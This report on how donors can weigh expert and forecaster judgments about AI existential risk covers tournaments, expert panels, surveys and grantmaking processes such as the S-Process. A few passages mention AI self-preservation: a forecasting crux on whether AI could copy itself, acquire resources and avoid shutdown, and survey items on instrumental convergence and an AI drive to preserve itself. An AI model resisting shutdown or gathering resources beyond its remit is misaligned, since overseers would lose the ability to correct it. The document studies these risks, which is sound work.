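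| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

On the probability scale, the concerned side seems to have deferred 250 times as much as the sceptics, but in log odds both sides moved about equally little. On either scale, both sides moved much less than people in laboratory experiments, who move an average of 39% of the way towards the advice they receive. The figures for the two sides are based on group medians, so some individuals may have moved more.

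The small overall shift in estimates mostly wasn't due to deference. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because the public and governments had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release that spring. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, further from the concerned group's estimates.

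Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, since both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree much about whether powerful AI was coming. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically important mental work. Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main disagreements that remained:

- How long AI will take to become far more capable than humans at everything. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.
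- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- Whether killing every human would be difficult even for a very advanced AI.
- How well society will respond to the danger.

Sceptics tended to reason from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants reasoned from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI systems do dangerous things first.

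The two groups' estimates were closer when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The concerned group gave a median 40% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy, and the sceptics gave 30%. Many sceptics found even their own estimates for this century alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

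Participants and the organisers also came up with about 250 cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers could change participants' minds about AI risk through 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should shrink their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by around 5%. A donor who waits until 2030 should therefore not expect the experts to agree by then.

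Another informative crux for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would assume a trusted colleague who changed their mind had learned something important. The views of the experts a donor defers to therefore depend partly on what other experts think. The project later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

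If neither side can persuade the other, a donor may decide to average their estimates, but the result depends heavily on the kind of average. The ordinary mean of the two medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.7%. Some forecasters use the geometric mean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record, combines its members' views this way after trimming the extremes.

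The geometric mean makes sense if both sides are making noisy guesses from similar evidence, since it treats their errors as multiplying the odds up or down. The ordinary mean makes sense if one side's view of the world is roughly right, the other's is wrong, and the donor has no idea which. The two sides still disagreed after so many hours, which looks more like the second case and would put the donor's estimate nearer 10%. But a donor who finds one view much more plausible should give it more weight.

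### A public talk at Harvard

People who know less about AI risk may be easier to persuade. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked more questions.

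Of about 180 people there, 89 completed the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies continue largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
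|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had heard less before the talk changed their answers more. They may have been deferring to Soares, or learning arguments that the others already knew. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The fall among experts means little because it comes from two people. The survey asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, so some people may have rated theirs lower because they realised during the talk how little they knew.

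Most listeners did not change their answers. If they took Soares to be arguing for the highest range, with a midpoint of 97.5%, they moved about 14% of the way toward that midpoint on average, and newcomers moved perhaps a quarter of the way. But the ranges were up to 20 points wide and would have hidden smaller shifts.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Although the survey was anonymous, people may have felt expected to give higher answers when they saw the same questions again an hour later. There was no control group to show how many would have changed their answers after an unrelated talk or one by a sceptic. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The speaker was also one of the two people who analysed the results.

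A randomised experiment could separate deference from learning. Some people would read a statement on AI risk signed by an expert, others would read the same statement unsigned, and the rest would read about something else. The difference in responses between the first two groups would show how much the expert's name matters.

Studies of messages and arguments don't directly test whom people trust. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message testing with 1,063 people that compared topics rather than speakers. In every demographic group, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of how different safety arguments shifted the views of 111 AI experts. People with machine learning training can judge such arguments better than most donors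 can, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a donor would respond to a famous name.

### Current estimates from a panel of experts

A donor who wants current figures can use the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

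The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey asked for the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. A member of the public who estimated 35% and then deferred to either group would roughly double their estimate.

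Superforecasters were therefore slightly more worried than experts about a serious AI accident, whereas in 2022 they had been much less worried than experts about extinction. The people and the questions differ, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the 2022 gap came less from superforecasters' general optimism about AI than from their doubts that an AI disaster could kill nearly everyone.

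Both groups thought that if such an event happens by 2050, it has an even chance of happening by 2035. That implies an overall chance of roughly one in three by 2035. Forecasts like these will eventually give experts a track record on harm from AI itself, which is closer to what donors care about than benchmark scores are.

The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

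| AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the figure for 2100 is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without assuming any particular speed. Opinions may have changed since 2022, but LEAP also recruited its experts differently, and many of them are prominent professors and economists. The lower figure may be due as much to this difference in recruitment as to what experts have learnt in four years.

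These conditional estimates are convenient for donors who have their own view of how fast AI is moving. Someone who thinks the two scenarios equally likely, and ignores everything in between, should put the risk by 2100 at about 6%. But a donor who takes the likelihood of the scenarios from a published figure, without reading the question behind it, can easily get it wrong. The institute at first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. An expert could be sure that 23% of the panel would say so, which would not make the rapid scenario the most popular choice, and still give it almost any probability. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the mistake, and the institute corrected its wording.

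The panel has underestimated AI so far, as the tournament's participants did. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems. The most sceptical quarter of experts gave at most 30%. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that OpenAI's agents had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, that month. In spring 2026, experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. One model reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

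This is a reason to give the rapid column more weight than most of the panel would have in 2025, but not to raise the 10% within that column, because the column already assumes rapid progress.

Superforecasters have been catching up with experts. The institute asked the panel in 2025 and again nine months later to rate how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale that runs up to events like the rise of humans. Superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 levels, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. By then superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, with a median of 2047 compared with 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

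Which profession a donor consults matters less than which individual. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts of AI progress. Only 7.8% of comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But individuals within each profession disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A donor who asks only one expert will therefore miss about half of the variation, even if that expert is honest about being unsure.

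### AI systems as forecasters

A donor can now also ask an AI system for a forecast. Researchers usually compare forecasters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

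In 2024, language models forecast about as well as the public. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives early results from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions, on which superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best models about 0.122 (lower is better). The models got that score only with help from human forecasts on some questions. A year later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported an AI system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system was compared with the median of about eight superforecasters per question, which is harder to match than a single superforecaster, though the questions were relatively easy.

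AI forecasters improved further in 2026. They took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in spring 2025.

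For questions that resolve, an AI forecaster is a cheap adviser whose record donors can check. It can answer hundreds of questions in a few months, enough to judge its calibration properly. A donor with $100,000 could ask it questions that few superforecasters would spend an afternoon on, such as how likely each alignment group is to hire the researchers it promises by next summer, or to publish its results within two years.

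Donors should rely on an AI system's forecasting record only for questions that were still open when the system answered. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to forget what it knows about past events doesn't make it answer as if it had never known. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a record may belong to a system that is no longer available.

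Like superforecasters, AI systems that forecast short-term events accurately may not be reliable on extinction risk. In the tournament, people's short-term accuracy was not associated with any particular view of the long-term risk, and there is little reason to assume that it would be for AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats as an open question whether good calibration on well-specified questions extends to vaguer and more distant ones, such as when AGI will arrive.

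An AI system's risk estimate may not be independent either. Language models learn from text that includes the published estimates of superforecasters, AI safety researchers and Yudkowsky, so a model's answer of 10% may be an average of estimates from people the donor has already consulted. Averaging a hundred of the model's answers would reduce random variation but not any bias from that text. The model's developer also has a commercial interest in how dangerous people think AI is.

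AI forecasters could still help indirectly by giving early, well-calibrated probabilities for the cruxes that sceptics and worriers agreed on. A donor would then know sooner whether AI is likely to become able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. But if learning the actual answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, a good forecast would close less of it.

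## Surveys of whom people defer to and how far experts agree

Researchers usually choose the adviser in experiments, but donors and community members choose their own, and hardly anyone has collected data on whom they pick. The main exception is an October 2022 survey, which grew out of Clarke's suggestion that people who state an AI timeline should name their sources.

### The 2022 deference survey

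*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported answers from 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a closely related forum. Respondents named the person or source they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, and could name themselves to indicate that they relied on their independent impression.

The two most common answers, "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, came up at least twice as often as any other. Cotra is a researcher at Open Philanthropy whose "biological anchors" report forecast powerful AI by comparing the computing power of machines and brains. Yudkowsky, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them.

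Clarke also calculated a score that gave 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, because a simple count treats them all the same. The two methods can produce different rankings. If ten people name one forecaster first and twenty name another third, the second forecaster leads by 20 to 10 on the count but trails by 20 to 30 on points. In the survey, the order shifted slightly, but the same names led.

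Clarke then grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report formed one cluster, Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute formed another, and Kokotajlo was alone in a third. Clarke acknowledged that other groupings were possible. In this one, the most popular expert and two of the next four shared much of their reasoning, so a newcomer who consulted all three would have heard fewer than three independent opinions.

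One commenter was surprised that so few respondents deferred to Metaculus, a forecasting site, or to surveys of AI researchers. The commenter thought this was good, because many researchers in those surveys gave inconsistent answers and forecasting isn't their job.

### What naming a source leaves out

The survey shows whom people say they defer to, but not how much. Scoring a respondent's three choices 3, 2 and 1 in effect gives them 50%, 33% and 17% of the weight. Someone who adopted Cotra's forecast outright and added two other names to fill in the form would produce the same score as someone who averaged all three.

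It also misses indirect deference. Suppose that out of 90 people, 30 name Cotra, 30 name themselves and 30 name someone else. If 10 of those who named themselves had picked up Cotra's forecast from friends, and 15 of those who named someone else had chosen a person who relied on Cotra, then 55 people would depend on Cotra's forecast, though only 30 named Cotra. The commenter on *Deference on AI timelines* who was surprised about Metaculus also suspected that there was indirect deference like this, and that the community deferred more than the results suggested.

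The answers from respondents who said they deferred to themselves are the hardest to interpret. People in these communities admire independent thinking, so some may have claimed more of it than they had. Anonymity doesn't fully remove this bias, because people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own. One commenter suggested that the results showed whom people *claim* to defer to. Respondents also had no common standard for how much checking makes a view independent. One person might read Cotra's report for an afternoon and call the conclusion their own, while another might rebuild the whole model and still say they deferred to Cotra.

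Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents probably don't represent the forums' users, let alone donors. The questions covered timelines but not P(doom) or grants. The survey ran a month before ChatGPT's release, and the list of people worth listening to has probably changed since. Nobody seems to have repeated it, so the best evidence on whom the AI safety community defers to is four years old.

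### The AI Impacts survey and its critics

Someone who doesn't want to rely on a few well-known names can defer to AI researchers as a group. For years, people usually did this by quoting AI Impacts, a research organisation whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues. As of October 2025 the 2024 results had not come out, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

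In the most quoted question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares. The median suits a donor who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean, about three times as high, suits one who cares about expected harm and considers every researcher equally likely to be right.

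The wording of the question also affected the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions. The median answer was 5% for the general version and for one limited to the next 100 years, but 10% for one limited to disasters caused by humans being unable to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

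Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He thought many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted, and some required respondents to assume that AI would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed to funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which promote effective altruism and its concern about AI.

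Grace told the magazine that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that she had also written up the counterarguments to AI causing extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a longer reply. Grace says funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of the money was used to pay respondents, in order to reduce bias. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have left in protest on seeing the word "extinction".

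Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about AI, yet their median estimate was also 5%. Bias is still possible, because about 85% of the people invited never answered. If half of the respondents would say 5% or more but only 40% of the non-respondents would, the share among everyone invited would be 41.5%, so the true median would be below 5%. But the critics would need to explain why the non-respondents differ so much from respondents who had barely considered the subject.

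The same result is a reason not to defer to the 5% median. Hardwig argued for trusting experts because they had spent years inquiring into a question. If researchers who have hardly thought about AI risk give the same median as the whole group, the figure may depend little on their expertise. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Grace also treats the forecasts as rough estimates, useful mainly for refuting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

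### What other surveys of experts find

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey that asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common.

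The 3% reported by O'Donovan and colleagues is compatible with AI Impacts' 5%, because a researcher can think there is a one in twenty chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues present their figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks, but their sample isn't obviously better than AI Impacts'. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final data are about 4.3% of those invited.

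A donor might also ask whether AI researchers know the arguments about catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Severin Field, tested this with 111 people, most of them academic machine learning researchers. One idea central to the case for AI risk is "instrumental convergence", which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.

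Field found that 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A donor who read that 78% of experts are concerned would therefore be wrong to infer that 78% think the danger is large.

Opinions in Field's survey fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that humans could turn it off, and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety concepts, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. For example, 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans) thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41%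 of the rest. But worry may instead lead people to read about AI safety. The link is also weak, since the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that one explains about 5% of the variation in the other. Reading a short article on AI risk had no clear effect on respondents' views. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

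The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed specialists in AI risk instead. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would have catastrophic consequences by late 2030, both if organisations and governments carried on as they were and if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the panel's average estimates for five of the risks.

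| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The study warns against combining the estimates this way because the risks are probably correlated.

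These figures are far above the 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030 that AI experts gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, mostly because the two studies define catastrophe differently. The tournament's definition required at least 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's required only a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a single very destructive hurricane can cost that much. The Delphi panel may also be unusually worried. Some members nominated themselves, and they estimated only the risks they claimed to know about.

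The panel still disagreed on priorities after three rounds of sharing reasons. When members listed the three risks that concerned them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random. Members also disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, which the averages in the table do not show.

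People who ask a chatbot will get a different estimate of the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. They estimated the risk at about 10%, twice the researchers' median. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened the uncertainty, mostly toward higher risks. The models share much of their training text, so their answers are far from independent.

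A donor who has decided to defer to "the experts" could therefore find 3%, 5%, 10%, 16%, 21.5% or 78%, all accurately reported. Some of these are probabilities and others are shares of researchers, and even the probabilities refer to different events. Forecasting panels such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoid some of the confusion by asking several groups the same precise questions. Someone who finds a figure elsewhere should check what respondents were asked before relying on it.

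### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans don't trust the people who run AI companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) found that 45% of US adults had no trust at all in them, 29% had "not so much" trust, and 3% had a lot. These leaders have the most access to the newest models but also the most to gain from releasing them, so the public's distrust is consistent with Goldman's advice to look at experts' interests.

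*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll from October in which about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. But 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party would handle it better than the other.

*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (2025) compared how US adults rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on qualities such as credibility, prudence and lack of bias. AI scientists had the lowest overall rating, mainly because people thought their work was having unintended consequences. Politics had less to do with people's views of AI scientists than with their views of climate scientists. Dror Walter, one of the researchers, told the Annenberg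 Public Policy Center that the public's unease "invites transparent, well-communicated ongoing assessment" of how well AI regulation works, including companies' self-regulation.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. None of these polls covered who should write the standards or decide whether a model meets them. An independent body would need experts, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work, or used to work, for the companies.

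Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, cite a study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Low trust therefore doesn't have to come from ignorance, and explaining the technology better may not make people more willing to defer to those who build it.

### Where experts and the public want different things

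The UK public and AI researchers agree much more about the harms of AI than about its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their own survey of AI researchers with an Office for National Statistics survey of the public. Both groups most often picked the same three harms: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

| | AI researchers (worldwide, 2024) | UK public (2023) |
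|---|---|---|
| Benefits match or outweigh risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI won't have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

These could all be differences in belief. Researchers use AI every day and may know about benefits that others haven't seen. Brauner and colleagues looked for a difference in values by asking 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate scenarios such as AI making medical diagnoses or deciding legal cases. Each participant rated 15 of the 71 scenarios on how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and how good or bad they were overall.

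Experts saw less risk and more benefit, as expected. But they also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when judging whether a development was good overall. To see why this matters, suppose an expert and a layperson both give a scenario 6 points for benefit and 5 for risk. If the expert gives 70% of the weight to benefit and 30% to risk, the overall score is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 5, or +2.7. If the layperson gives 40% to benefit and 60% to risk, it is −0.6. They agree about what AI would do but not about whether they want it. (These weights are invented, and the real gap may be smaller.)

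Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of about 2.5% a year. But the experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

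Neither study proves that values cause the whole gap. Experts may reject a job guarantee because they think it would work badly, which is a belief about economics. When people rate "risk", one person may also be rating how likely a harm is and another how unfair it would be. Still, if groups with similar forecasts want different policies, better forecasts alone won't settle what to do.

### Why this limits what people can delegate

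Someone can defer to an expert's estimate of a risk without deferring to the expert's judgment of whether the risk is worth taking. Suppose a company wants to release an AI model, and an official accepts an expert's estimate that there is a 5% chance of disaster. If the official thinks the disaster would be 10 times as bad as a successful release would be good, the release is worthwhile as long as the risk is below 9.1% (1/11), so 5% is acceptable. If the disaster would be 50 times as bad, the limit is 2.0% (1/51), and 5% is too high. An official who asks the expert only whether the model is "safe enough" will get an answer that depends on how bad the expert thinks a disaster would be relative to the benefit of a successful release, without learning what the expert assumed.

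Technical knowledge doesn't qualify anyone to choose that ratio for other people. The Delphi panel rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and gave developers and governments the most responsibility for dealing with them. So the people most at risk are mostly not the ones making the decisions. Panel members also disagreed about who should be responsible, for example whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm done by AI systems that use it. The study describes this disagreement as largely normative, so more data would not resolve it.

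A probability estimate can depend on value judgements about what counts as a catastrophe. The Delphi study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion of losses as catastrophic. If the two are equally bad, that implies $100,000 per death, whereas US government agencies usually value preventing a death at over $10 million. The study acknowledges that its thresholds may not be equivalent, but a donor who cares mainly about deaths could easily read its 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities as the chance of a million people dying, when much of it may be the chance of an expensive cyberattack.

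This is less of a problem for a donor with $100,000 than for the public. The donor can look for a grantmaker with similar values, ask how they would weigh a small chance of preventing extinction against more certain benefits now, and go elsewhere if they dislike the answer. Most people have no say in which experts advise their government. They can accept the experts' forecasts and still reasonably object to the experts deciding how much risk is acceptable.

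## How the S-Process lets funders delegate grants to evaluators

A funder who has found two grantmakers with suitable values still has to decide how much money each should direct. Most votes would require the funder to pick one delegate, but $100,000 can be divided between both. The S-Process works out the split from how much the funder says they value each further dollar an evaluator directs, just as evaluators state how much they value each further dollar to a project. The S stands for "simulation", because funders can see where their money would go under many different delegations before they choose one.

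### A marginal value function in numbers

An evaluator's main job in the S-Process is to write a marginal value function for each application. The function shows how valuable the next dollar would be, given how much money the project already has. That value usually falls as the project gets more money, because a team spends its first dollars on what it needs most.

Suppose two evaluators, Alice and Bob, assess the donor's two alignment proposals and give these values per dollar, in arbitrary units:

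| Money the project already has | Alice: lie detection | Alice: theory | Bob: lie detection | Bob: theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

If Alice directs the whole $100,000, the first $50,000 goes to lie detection, which she values at 10. The second $50,000 goes to theory, which she values at 7, because she values further money for lie detection at only 6. If she had been limited to voting for one proposal, lie detection would have got everything. Bob would give all $100,000 to theory.

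The software can also simulate splits between them. Alice and Bob take turns giving small amounts to whatever they value most, taking into account what the other has already given:

| Amount Bob directs | Lie detection gets | Theory gets |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $75,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The donor can let Bob allocate up to half the money without changing either grant, because Bob would only be funding theory work that Alice would otherwise have funded. Whom the donor trusts more matters only beyond that point, which would be hard to guess without the simulation.

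The donor chooses a row by writing a similar function for the evaluators. Suppose the donor values the first $25,000 Alice directs at 8 per dollar, anything more she directs at 5, and every dollar Bob directs at 6. Alice then directs $25,000 and Bob directs $75,000. To get a bigger share, Alice has to persuade the donor that her judgement is better, since multiplying all her own numbers by ten would leave her priorities and her share unchanged.

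### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund runs it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve evaluators and one funder, Jaan Tallinn. The evaluators wrote, discussed and revised their functions during the round. Tallinn wrote functions for deferring to each evaluator and could make some final adjustments to the grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that evaluators in an earlier round chose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person marks every topic they think is worth the time. This focuses a short meeting on the disagreements most evaluators care about. Discussion also makes the evaluators less independent, as in a Delphi study.

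The 2025 round had a Main Track with six evaluators, and a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track with three each. Applicants could ask to enter the Fairness or Freedom Track, but the boundaries between tracks were loose. Freedom Track evaluators recommended $13.99 million, while applications aimed at freedom received only $11.82 million in total, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom Track's money went to projects that had not applied under that heading.

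The fund also averaged all the evaluators' functions, weighted to give each person equal influence, to create an artificial evaluator called the Synthetic Mean Recommender. An average favours different projects than an enthusiast would. Suppose Alice rates one project 10 and Bob rates it 0, while both rate another project 6. Alice would fund the first project, but its average rating is only 5, so the Synthetic Mean Recommender would fund the second.

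The 2025 grants suggest this happened in practice. FAR AI, a research organisation, received $676,000 of its $919,000 through the Synthetic Mean, so many evaluators probably liked it without ranking it first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received nothing through the Synthetic Mean, but the Freedom Track recommended $1.56 million of its $1.61 million. The comparison is rough, because the average evaluator would also have given nothing to a project that others had already funded generously.

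Nine of the twelve evaluators, including Nate Soares of MIRI, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Irene Solaiman, let the fund publish their names. Anonymity may protect the other three from lobbying by applicants, but it stops outsiders from checking their records. Even the named evaluators are hard to assess, because the fund publishes its recommendations by track. Outsiders can't tell, for example, which of the three Freedom Track evaluators, one of them anonymous, wanted to fund MIRI so heavily.

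Evaluators also have little time for each application. In the 2026 round, more than 200 applications remained after an initial filter, and the fund expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours, enough for about nine minutes per application. Evaluators have to skim every application but investigate only some in detail, and some evaluators work far more than 30 hours. A funder who delegates to a busy expert may therefore get the expert's existing opinions about well-known organisations more than a fresh assessment.

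### What Lightcone Commons offers to funders

Tallinn could set up a process like this because he was giving away tens of millions of dollars. In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka (2026) announced a platform that lets many funders share such a process. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates the forum LessWrong and helped develop the software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He argued that wealthy people often ask relatives or old friends to manage their giving, and that foundations rarely attract the best evaluators.

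Each evaluator submits a funding order, a list of where they would send money if they were the only funder. An evaluator might put everything into project Alpha until the next dollar would do as much good at Beta, then fund both until Gamma is just as good. Funders can rank projects in the same way, and they can also rank evaluators. A funder might follow the recommendations of one evaluator, Alice, until her next recommendation is only as good as Bob's, and then follow both.

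The time Habryka advises funders to spend depends on how much they delegate:

- Two or three hours is enough for a funder who brings an evaluator they already trust.
- About 10 hours is needed to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, by reading their assessments and watching their debates.
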